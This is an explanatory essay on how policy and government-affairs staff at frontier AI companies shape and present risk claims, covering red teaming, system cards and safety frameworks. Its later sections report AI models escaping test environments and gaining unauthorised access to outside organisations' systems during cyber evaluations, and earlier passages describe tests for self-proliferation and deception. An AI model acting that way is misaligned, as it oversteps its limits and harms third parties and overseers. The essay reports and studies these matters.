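# How policy and government-affairs staff come to speak for AI companies on risk

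## Who the policy staff are and what it means to speak for the company on risk

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They regularly make public claims about how dangerous their models are, in the reports that accompany new models, testimony to legislatures, comments on bills, and calls to ministries after something has gone wrong. Most of the people who deliver those claims to governments work in policy departments, while most of those who ran the tests behind them work in research. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much the policy departments shape a company's position on risk, or whether they do so with the researchers or by bypassing them. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, reporters, former employees, and employees who talk anonymously.

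### Four jobs

Government-affairs staff represent the company to legislators, ministries and regulators. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described one such task in the autumn of 2026, after the press got hold of a draft AI safety bill from the company. Federal policymakers had wanted to know what Anthropic's proposals would look like as a bill, he explained, so the company translated them into legislative language and shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. (The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, whose title gives his own opinion of the text.)

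Policy researchers study the effects and governance of AI and publish what they find. Anthropic, for example, has a team of economists who track how AI affects jobs.

Product-policy staff write the rules on what users and models may do. In a typical case, election rules, they decide which political requests Claude, Anthropic's model, should help with and which count as abuse. Someone then has to check whether the rules matter in practice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations in which about 0.002% of requests, or one in 50,000, broke the election rules.

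Technical safety staff test models for dangerous behaviour and build safeguards. They might give a model a simulated computer network to break into, switch off the filters that would normally stop it, and count how often it gets in.

People inside and outside the companies use "policy team" for any of the first three jobs. If a former employee says that "the policy team" held up a paper, the objection may have come from a lobbyist worried about a bill, an economist who doubted the method, or someone who drafts usage rules. People also move between these kinds of work. Anna Makanju, who ran OpenAI's policy work until 2024, had earlier set policies on election interference and content at Facebook, according to Stanford Law School's *Anna Makanju*, and that is closer to product policy than to lobbying. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came to OpenAI from journalism, worked there first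 in communications and then as policy director, and now heads a research unit at Anthropic, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). A job title is therefore weak evidence of what somebody did in a particular dispute.

### Three powers

Influence over a company's view of risk comes in three forms that are easy to run together.

Three powers shape how an AI company handles risk. The first is producing the evidence, by choosing what to test, running the test and writing down the result. The second is stating the company's position, by choosing the words that a regulator or a senator will take as the view of OpenAI or Anthropic. The third is deciding what the company does, such as whether it delays a release or pays for a further safeguard.

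An employee can have one of these and lack the others. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, plainly has the second. In an early 2025 Axios interview, *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, he said the global conversation about AI had changed: "Maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity." He added that companies like his had "gotten pretty comfortable" with how they were deploying the technology responsibly. The first remark is a judgement about what matters most, which a head of global affairs is as entitled to make as anyone else. But the remark about deployment is partly a claim about safeguards, which technical staff can check, and the interview doesn't show whether any of them had agreed to it.

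OpenAI's language about the power to decide is suggestive but vague. In July 2026 the company moved its safety teams closer to its research teams, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relays the statement from Wired. Such a role is less than a vote on whether to launch, and much less than a veto.

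The powers also affect one another. A company that has told a government it will not release a model without a certain safeguard will find it harder to change that decision later. Whoever sets the testing budget determines which evidence will exist.

### Strengthening and displacing

Policy staff *strengthen* technical safety staff when they bring a technical finding, with its uncertainty intact, to a decision or an audience it would not otherwise have reached. They *displace* technical safety staff when the company sets or changes its position on a technical risk question without involving the people who produced the evidence, or overrules them without stating a reason.

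Suppose testers have a model attempt ten simulated break-ins. It succeeds at four, and the testers write that a more patient attacker could probably get better results from it. A government-affairs employee strengthens the testers' voice by telling ministry officials, who would never have read the technical report, "four out of ten, and perhaps more with effort". If the employee instead tells them that the model gives attackers no meaningful help, and the testers learn of this claim from a newspaper, the company has displaced the testers.

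Now suppose the executives hear the testers out and release the model anyway, explaining that existing hacking tools work just as well. The testers have lost the argument, but this is not displacement, because they took part and the company gave a reason, good or bad, that others can examine. Without this distinction, every commercial decision that a safety researcher dislikes would count as displacement.

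Outsiders can compare a model's system card with the testimony or submission in which the company's policy staff describe the same model, to see whether the staff made a finding sound more certain. A system card is the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. If both the number and its caveat appear in the testimony or submission, the staff have preserved the uncertainty. It is much harder to tell whether the finding would have reached that audience anyway, although if a regulator cites a result and credits a company briefing for it, that is decent evidence that it would not have.

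The signs of displacement are different. The company's public position may go further than its system card supports, or it may change without any new test. A researcher may resign and explain why. None of these proves displacement on its own. Only knowing who took part in the decision would settle the question, and companies usually keep that private.

The public record is also skewed. Press coverage probably overstates displacement, because briefings that go well don't make news and employees who lose an argument have a reason to call a reporter. Company publications are biased toward understating it.

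### Why the jobs pull apart

It matters who presents risk estimates because the estimates are imprecise. A test shows what a model did under certain conditions, and deciding from that whether the model is safe enough to release takes judgement. Two people can describe the same result honestly and leave a minister with quite different impressions. Time pressure makes this worse. Chen told OpenAI's staff in the July 2026 memo that the company was training models at a much faster cadence and that release cycles had shortened, which left it with "bigger coordination challenges around safety".

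Governments want someone who can answer for the whole company, rather than several researchers with different views. David Robinson, who headed policy planning at OpenAI, recalled that when ChatGPT became popular, the company had 100 million users and three people doing public policy. Senior officials would ask for a conversation and, he said, "there was nobody who could pick up the phone".

In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that employees are free to take part in politics, but that when they do, "they speak for themselves and not OpenAI". The post's immediate subject was Leading the Future, a political fundraising group (a super PAC) to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million. OpenAI stated that no outside political group speaks for it.

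Some pressure for that statement had come from inside the company. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* cites one employee who said that staff had pressed Lehane on the matter at a tense meeting in May. The post appeared shortly afterwards, though the timing does not prove that the meeting caused it. OpenAI told Transformer that Lehane had advised when the group was starting up and had no current involvement. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at the company, welcomed the post because "we can now show congressional staff this blogpost". His comment suggests that technical staff at OpenAI do talk to legislators. However, they cannot speak in the company's name and depend on global affairs for that.

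The people who can speak for an AI company on risk have seldom run a test themselves. Ann O'Leary, whom OpenAI hired in January 2026 as vice president of global policy, had been chief of staff to California's governor, an adviser to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and a partner-level recruit at a large law firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). Sarah Heck, the head of public policy at Anthropic, previously worked at the White House National Security Council and the payments company Stripe. Such backgrounds are ordinary for these jobs, but they mean that when an official asks how sure the company is about a test result, the person in the room has to rely on somebody else's account of it.

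### How fast the departments grew

OpenAI's global affairs team grew from three people at the start of 2023 to 35 in June 2024, and the company was aiming for 50 by the end of that year, according to Financial Times figures cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure*. The staff worked from Belgium, Ireland, Singapore and Brazil as well as the United States. But OpenAI spent only $340,000 lobbying the American government in the first quarter of 2024, compared with $3.1 million for Google and $7.6 million for Meta.

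Policy hiring has since extended to the American state level. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported three hires that September. Jessica Schumer, who had led Amazon's public policy work in New York, took the Northeast, and Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican policy veteran from Meta, took the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan, who took state cyber defence policy, only partly fits the pattern of political résumés, as his more than twenty years of experience span cybersecurity and public policy.

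In March 2026, Anthropic said it was expanding its public policy team, opening its first Washington office that spring and adding policy staff abroad.

### Who leads them, and who they answer to

Reporting lines matter because they determine who hears an objection first. Umoh writes in *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge* that a chief communications officer's position in the hierarchy determines how much access and influence they have when the company makes decisions. The same is presumably true of heads of policy and heads of safety.

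At OpenAI, Lehane was still chief global affairs officer in November 2026. He had also been interim head of communications since January, but Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* that Hazelbaker would take over that role in early December and report to Brockman. Forlini does not say to whom Lehane reports. The safety teams have reported separately, to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, since July 2026. If Glaese's staff and Lehane's could not settle a disagreement themselves, it would therefore have to go up to the top executives to reach anyone with authority over both departments.

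Anthropic has split the work differently. In March 2026 it created the Anthropic Institute, led by Clark as Head of Public Benefit, and moved into it the economists, the researchers on social effects and the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models. Heck's public policy team is separate from the Institute and argues for the company's positions. In August Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, its first chief global affairs officer. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). He left the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep Anthropic to its public-benefit mission, to take the job. Neither Dastin nor the March announcement makes clear whether Heck now reports to Cuéllar, or who Clark reports to. Jared Kaplan, the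 chief science officer, is responsible for evaluating models and reducing risk, so evidence about danger comes from at least two parts of the company.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI groups are part of much older companies whose lobbying departments also handle antitrust, privacy and advertising. Joel Kaplan took over global affairs at Meta from Nick Clegg in January 2025, and Kent Walker was president of global affairs at Google and its parent, Alphabet, that year. Either post may have changed hands by the end of 2026. The titles do not show how those departments work with the people who test models.

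### From Makanju to Lehane

OpenAI's change of policy chief in 2024 is the best-documented handover of the power to speak for one of these companies. Makanju had led its dealings with policymakers through the launch of ChatGPT, and sat behind its chief executive, Sam Altman, when he proposed a licensing regime for large language models to the Senate in May 2023. Lehane, a veteran of the Clinton White House and of Airbnb, had been advising OpenAI as a consultant and helped Altman return after the board removed him in November 2023. He joined the staff in early 2024 as vice president of public works, at first alongside Makanju. He told Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI is "critical infrastructure"* (2024) that he would work with "the next circle of stakeholders" beyond elected officials, such as schools and health care.

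By the end of August, Chris Lehane was vice president of global policy and Makanju was vice president of global impact. Accounts of the reason differ. OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company was restructuring global affairs for a new phase of growth, and Agarwal (2024), in *OpenAI Appoints Political Veteran Chris Lehane as Head of Global Policy*, wrote that Makanju would remain a key liaison with governments. A former employee told Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, that the company had moved Makanju involuntarily to a less prominent role. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel. The titles are consistent with both accounts, and the second relies on one anonymous source.

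It isn't clear that OpenAI's safety staff lost their advocate when Lehane took over policy from Makanju. A former Biden administration official told Lapowsky that Makanju "genuinely cared about AI safety", but he had never worked directly with Lehane and so could not compare them. OpenAI also says that it already opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, before Lehane officially took over. Lehane's own message has changed a lot since 2025. Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* reports that in a November 2026 essay he called for enforceable safety standards, independent assessments and ways to shut down dangerous systems. Between his 2025 statement and that essay, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, and voters grew more hostile to AI. Those events probably explain more of the shift than Lehane's character does. The public record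 doesn't show whether the technical staff had any hand in either statement.

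## Policy researchers who test models for risk

Makanju and Lehane came to OpenAI from corporate policy and politics, and they relied on others for evidence about its models, including some colleagues in the policy department. From 2019, policy researchers at OpenAI studied how people might misuse its models, and they later recruited outsiders to attack models before release. Anthropic put a whole team of model testers under its head of policy, where the team stayed until March 2026. These employees work beside the people who use their evidence in argument, which helps when a senator asks what a test found but is awkward if the finding is bad for the company.

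### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI initially withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It first published a version less than a tenth of that size, then released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

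This staged release was meant to let OpenAI learn from each step before taking the next, and the policy team did much of the learning. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) reports on the experiment. Its co-authors included Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and Miles Brundage, a research scientist on the policy team, as well as Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who had helped to build the model.

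OpenAI watched for misuse of the smaller models and gave outside research groups early access to the larger ones. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model because the last doubling in size had made so little difference. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on extremist texts and found that it could then write propaganda for those ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on by itself.

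The Cornell survey is a rare case in which the public can see a social-science result feed into a decision to release a model. The result was narrow, though, because how far readers believe one article is little evidence of what a spam operation could do with a million articles.

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the staged release. They complained that withholding the model stopped others from checking OpenAI's claims, and some thought the warnings were publicity. In August 2019 two young computer scientists from Brown University trained and published their own version of the largest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, so OpenAI's caution delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which is consistent both with staging having worked and with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous.

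### Outside testers and the first system cards

OpenAI later had a dedicated Policy Research team. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, its former head, Brundage, credits that team and its successor, AGI Readiness, with "starting our external red teaming program and driving the first several OpenAI system cards".

In external red teaming, a company brings in outsiders who know a field in which the model could do harm, such as chemistry or election fraud, and gives them access before its public release. They try to make the model produce something it shouldn't, then report the prompts that worked. Staff sort the reports, engineers retrain the model or add filters, and the testers try again. When OpenAI tested the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, it found that a user who could not ask for a picture of blood might get much the same picture by asking for red liquid. For GPT-4,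 in March 2023, the company recruited more than 50 outside experts. One group, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help, and found it ineffective at this.

Such testing can show that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will run into it. It can also miss a whole field if nobody invites an expert. Choosing the testers is therefore a judgement about which risks matter. If Brundage's account is right, policy researchers had a large say in that judgement at OpenAI.

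A system card puts some of the results on the public record, so regulators who weren't invited to a briefing can read them. Brundage's claim about the early cards comes from a farewell post about his own work, but it has some support elsewhere, since he and Pamela Mishkin, who later led economic research within AGI Readiness, co-wrote the DALL·E 2 card. His word "driving" could mean writing the cards, coordinating the people who ran the tests, or insisting that OpenAI publish anything at all. In any case, technical staff must have supplied many of the measurements.

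### The end of AGI Readiness

Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Brundage advised the company's executives and board on whether OpenAI could handle increasingly powerful models and whether the rest of the world could. He left in October 2024, and the AGI readiness team broke up.

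When Brundage left OpenAI, he said that neither it nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that the rest of the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial, and he said that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question. His reasons for leaving included constraints on what he could publish and a wish to be less biased. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and he was sure that some bias had crept into his own analysis. The same caution applies to anyone who assesses risk from inside a developer, including technical staff.

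OpenAI moved the economists under Ronnie Chatterji, its new chief economist, and the other staff to various teams. Brundage worked with Josh Achiam on handing over some projects to Achiam's new Mission Alignment team. These reassignments did not include a successor to Brundage as adviser to the executives and the board.

OpenAI kept testing its models after the team closed. *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by September 2025 OpenAI's red-team programme was feeding into its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, and sat close to technical security and research. This may be a normal progression, in which policy researchers start a practice and engineers take it over once it becomes routine. I would not say the same of the team's advice, because red-teamers can report what a model does without telling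 a board whether the company is ready for it. Brundage did not accuse OpenAI of closing the team to silence it. He thought policy research, more often than safety and security work, was better done outside a company.

### Designing tests for others to run

Policy researchers can also shape the evidence by proposing tests for others to run. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane, a governance researcher at Google DeepMind, published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* with colleagues, including Clark, from several developers, universities and nonprofits. They asked developers to run two kinds of test. A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model could do extreme harm, for instance by attacking computer networks, manipulating people or helping someone acquire a weapon. An *alignment evaluation* tests whether the model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. A developer needs both, because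 a malicious user could still do harm with a well-behaved model that has dangerous skills.

They also wrote that developers should use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, what to tell outsiders, and how tightly to guard the system. The paper thus tied each test to a decision, as a policy researcher would.

In March 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Mary Phuong reported tests of this kind on the company's Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model can spread and sustain itself) and a model's ability to reason about itself. The team found no strong dangerous capabilities but saw early warning signs. Phuong and Shevlane co-wrote both papers, which partly explains how the proposal reached the laboratory. The practice was older than the 2023 paper, as the Alignment Research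 Center had already tested GPT-4.

### Anthropic puts its testers under policy

In September 2025 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team was part of the policy division, which Clark led. Its roughly 15 researchers looked for ways to misuse the company's models in biology, cybersecurity and autonomous operation. Anthropic's other safety teams, including the one that trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, reported to technical leaders. Goldman found it unusual that the red team belonged to the policy division, and also that the company had explicitly told it to publicise its findings.

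Most of the team would count as technical staff anywhere else. Keane Lucas, who presented Claude's results in hacking contests at the DEF CON hacker convention that August, has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. Logan Graham, the team's leader, has one in machine learning and spent two years advising Britain's prime minister on science and technology. The team also had three physicists and a bioengineering expert. Anthropic hired people who could run tests and put them under a policy chief, whereas policy researchers at OpenAI had learned to organise tests.

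Clark called placing the team in the policy department a "very intentional decision". He wanted the team to generate evidence that would guide both the company's choices and public debate, and a policy department has the contacts to bring that evidence into the debate. The team started its own blog, Red, in the summer of 2025. Anthropic used it to publish cyber tests of its Claude 4 models, run with an outside firm, Pattern Labs, and lighter experiments such as letting Claude run a small shop in the office for about a month.

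Clark also passed the team's technical findings to government. Anthropic had told the White House in official submissions that it expected "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027", and Clark said that this forecast came directly from the team's new tests. He trusted the rising scores because nobody had published the tests, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. Using unpublished tests is a good defence against that kind of error, but it also meant that officials could not inspect them. Predicting a date for powerful AI from better scores on cyber tasks also takes a lot of judgement.

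### From a biology test to a decision

The team's work on biological weapons is the easiest to follow from test to decision. Over six months in 2023, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours with an Anthropic model. They worked out what information would be dangerous and how accurate it would have to be, then tried to extract it through a secure version of the model without the usual monitoring. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reported that the model sometimes gave expert-level answers, though in most of the areas studied this was rare. The company thought that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone. It called the effect probably small but fast-growing, and warned of real risks within two or three years. It said it was briefing governments and other developers on the details, and called for new,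 impartial third parties to run such tests.

By March 2025, Claude had gone, within a year, from trailing world-class virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to comfortably beating them. In a small trial, novices with the newest model did somewhat better at weapons-related planning than people without one, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality. Anthropic concluded in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key steps. It also wrote that the models were getting closer to the threshold at which its own rules required stronger protection, and that it was investing in safeguards to have them ready in time.

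Those rules are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities and sorts them into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Their next test was Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. In the system card, Anthropic described a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%.

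Several groups handled that evidence before it became a decision:

- The Frontier Red Team ran the capability tests and wrote a report.
- A separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised the report.
- Both documents went to Jared Kaplan, who was then the responsible scaling officer as well as chief science officer, and to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two of them set the safety level.
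- The company announced the result with the launch, and Kaplan explained it to Time magazine.

On paper, the policy department supplied the main evidence, but its head, Clark, neither made the decision nor was the public face of the announcement. As a co-founder, he may well have had a say informally. But the procedure let the testers take their findings directly to the chief executive, and it let a team outside the policy department object. This counts as strengthening under the definition used here, because a finding from the laboratory reached the two people who could act on it.

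Anthropic chose ASL-3, which meant tighter security around the model's weights (the file of learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it) and filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It said it could no longer rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It had not concluded that the model had done so, and called the step "precautionary and provisional". Some of that caution did not reach the public, though no lobbyist had exaggerated the finding. Goldman quoted the phrase but then wrote that the designation means the model significantly enhances a user's ability to obtain or make such weapons.

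The decision came a little under two years after the 2023 warning, near the early end of the company's forecast. This supports the forecast only modestly, because the company that made it also ran most of the tests that later seemed to confirm it.

### Whether the placement bends the evidence

Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. She said that by putting its red team under policy, Anthropic was signalling that catastrophic risks are also political, reputational and regulatory matters. This probably gave the company leverage in Washington, but it also showed "how security and safety talk doubles as strategy".

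Clark expected the team's work to lead eventually to a far larger market for AI, but said that "the primary motivating purpose" was to learn about safety. In its March 2025 account, Anthropic had said more bluntly that the work "helps us move faster, not slower", because thresholds agreed in advance let the company proceed with more confidence. A year later, Clark told The Verge that spending on safety is a source of profit rather than a cost, according to a Japanese report, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIと社会課題の研究機関「Anthropic Institute」を設立* (2026). Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department official, said that companies that build their strategy around safety and transparency gain credibility with regulators and help to shape the rules, and that trust determines who gets the most valuable deployments.

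Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a harsher version of the charge, accusing Amodei of using fear of AI to win rules that would help Anthropic and hurt its rivals. Amodei called Huang's comments "an outrageous lie" and a "bad-faith distortion". Both men have a commercial interest in the dispute, as Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who builds AI and Anthropic sells models.

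Any profit Anthropic makes from talking about risk matters here mainly if it changes what the team finds or publishes. A team told to publicise danger gets more attention for an alarming result, but a company selling a model would prefer a reassuring one. The published results don't look like simple exaggeration. The March 2025 account included the novices' failed weapons plan and reported that models could not yet attack a realistic network of about 50 machines without special tools from researchers. Lucas told his DEF CON audience that Claude sometimes made up "flags", the secret codes that contestants must steal to prove a successful hack.

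A subtler bias could come from who joins the team. Graham described himself as "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that models will keep getting better, and said that people who choose the team are probably more AGI-pilled than most. They may be quicker to imagine dangerous uses, which is useful in a red team, but also quicker to see a trend in a few rising scores. A critical reader outside the team, like the stress-testing group in the ASL-3 decision, is a better remedy than changing who the team reports to.

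Some critics think the tests themselves are a bigger problem than incentives. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Wall Street Journal that there is no method of "safely and effectively testing these kinds of systems". If he is right, an honest and well-placed team could still certify a dangerous model as safe. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought catastrophic risks were overblown.

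Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, proposed judging Anthropic by whether it would give up business when its policy team had a well-founded worry about national security. In his view nobody could know yet, because the answer would depend on who led the company when the time came. Graham replied, in effect, that the team takes the risks very seriously and wants the fastest path to reducing them. That is sincere enough, but it doesn't settle Lin's question. The release of Opus 4 doesn't settle it either. The safeguards cost money and must have blocked some harmless questions, but the model went on sale the same day that Anthropic announced them. Anthropic changed the terms of the release because of the evidence but, as far as outsiders can tell, didn't delay it. A clearer case would be one in which the company lost a launch or a large customer because of the team's findings.

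### The move to the Anthropic Institute

When Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026, it moved the Frontier Red Team there from the policy department. The Institute started with about 30 staff, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society and security*. Clark moved with the team and continued to lead it, while Heck took over public policy.

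Anthropic said the Institute would tell the world what the company was learning, and that its staff would report "candidly". It did not present the arrangement as a way to keep evidence separate from lobbying, but the timing suggests a possible reason to do so. Anthropic had just sued 17 federal agencies after the American government labelled it a supply-chain risk, and findings on national security would have been easy to dismiss if they had come from the department handling that dispute. This is a guess about motive, and Anthropic may simply have wanted a bigger research group.

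The clearest gain is that one manager no longer directs both groups. Before March, Clark could set the testers' priorities and also decide what Anthropic's lobbyists asked for. Now, if Heck's staff dislike a finding, they have to take it up with Clark, who helped found the company and no longer runs their department. That could protect the testers well, but the protection would depend heavily on Clark.

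The policy team and the researchers who test models still need each other. Anthropic lists model safety and transparency first among the priorities for Heck's team, and she can hardly argue about them without the testers' results. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes the researchers' work as turning technical findings into useful evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry, which is much the same job Clark gave them in the policy department. Anthropic also says that Societal Impacts, another of the Institute's three teams, works closely with Policy.

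Contact of this sort is not a problem in itself, since legislators can't learn of a finding unless someone tells them about it. It would become a problem if Heck's department could reword or delay a result because it weakened the case for a bill. Anthropic has not said publicly whether the department can do this.

The reorganisation separated the testers from the people who lobby, but the testers went on doing policy research. One of their projects around the time of the move was technical. They had Claude scan the code of the Firefox browser for vulnerabilities, and later tested whether the model could develop ways to exploit them by itself, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. But the Institute's research agenda, which Anthropic (2026) published in May, also includes questions about how insurers and markets might put a price on AI risk, whether AI favours attackers over defenders, and what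 equivalent of the Cold War hotline an AI crisis would require. The company wrote that many of these questions would drive the red team's research.

Anthropic also promised in the agenda that the Institute would shape the company's decisions. As an example, it cited cyber threat analyses that feed into Project Glasswing, which it described as a different approach to releasing technology. It also expected the Institute's work to become an important input for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that happens, the testers' evidence can reach people outside management. But this input is only advice, and the company gave no rule for what follows if the Institute recommends against a release.

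### What has happened since

The new arrangement had its first public test that summer. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It published the findings on 30 July as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, under the Frontier Red Team's name.

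Anthropic published this finding even though it was embarrassing. But it began looking only after a rival's disclosure had made the subject hard to avoid, so the episode is better evidence that Anthropic will publish bad news than that it will look for it. Anthropic's *Alignment* also lists a separate assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, published by the company's Alignment team, which is not among the three teams that moved to the Institute. So a second group of researchers could examine how the models had behaved, much as the stress-testing team had checked the report on Opus 4.

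Clark still tells officials what they should do about AI, although he heads the testers and somebody else now runs the lobbying. He sits on an AI commission of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. In a lecture at the 2026 annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank, he urged governments to prepare for AI that speeds up science and could also help people make biological or cyber weapons. He said they had a "small number of years" to act, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*.

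The person in charge changed again in August, when Cuéllar took over policy and government relations at Anthropic. The company did not mention the Institute in describing his job. But he had been a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust since January, and Anthropic developed the Institute's agenda with the Trust before publishing it in May. He may therefore have helped choose the questions that the company's testers are working on.

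## Who writes a frontier safety framework

A test result changes what a company does only if someone has the authority to act on it, and usually only if someone has decided beforehand what should follow. Companies record these decisions in a frontier safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model shows them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. The people who draft a framework influence how much weight the company will give to findings that are still years away.

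### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks have the same six parts. Each part needs input from technical staff, but an editor can change any of them without running a new test.

| Part | What technical staff must supply | What wording alone can change |
|---|---|---|
| List of risks | A credible account of how a model could cause the harm | Which harms count, and which go into another document |
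| Capability threshold | A description of the dangerous ability and a way to recognise it | How far a model must go before it crosses the line |
| Test | The method, the result and its uncertainty | How often testing happens and how hard testers must try |
| Required safeguard | Evidence that the protection works and can be built | Which attackers it has to stop |
| Decision-maker | A recommendation | Who approves, and who hears objections first |
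| Public promise | An estimate of whether the company can keep it | "Will", "aim to" or "may" |

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks covered by its framework, which had included tests for it in the first version, from December 2023. Fortune (2025) described this as turning mandatory tests for disinformation and harm to democracy into a voluntary consideration. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and by monitoring for violations, so a risk that technical staff had measured became largely a matter for product policy. In February 2026, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its list, along with its references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy and guessed that Anthropic now thinks these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe.

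Thresholds are more technical, but their wording matters just as much. Anthropic rewrote its thresholds for AI that does AI research three times between February and July 2026. The old rules had two. The lower was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher was a dramatic speed-up in progress. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept a version of the higher one, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April it specified that this meant AI progress as a whole, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress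 would have been far slower without AI's help. A model could therefore double researchers' productivity without reaching the threshold.

Anthropic gives a technical reason. It wants to detect when AI progress begins to accelerate itself, and has found that point hard to define. It had also already published a report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, which was much of what it would have had to do if a model crossed the lower threshold. Even so, Anthropic dropped the threshold that its newest model was closest to.

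A change to a footnote can similarly affect safeguards. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote on its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded some insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the new wording excluded every sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through an employee stealing the model. That is a reasonable argument about threats, and technical staff could have made it, but the edit also made the standard easier for the company to meet the following week.

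Editors have the least freedom with the rules on testing, because somebody has to run the test and report a number. Even there, Anthropic's 2024 revision lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six and removed a rule on how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities. The company said that the shorter interval had forced its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late and that some tests had not used basic prompting techniques.

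### Who drafted, signed and announced them

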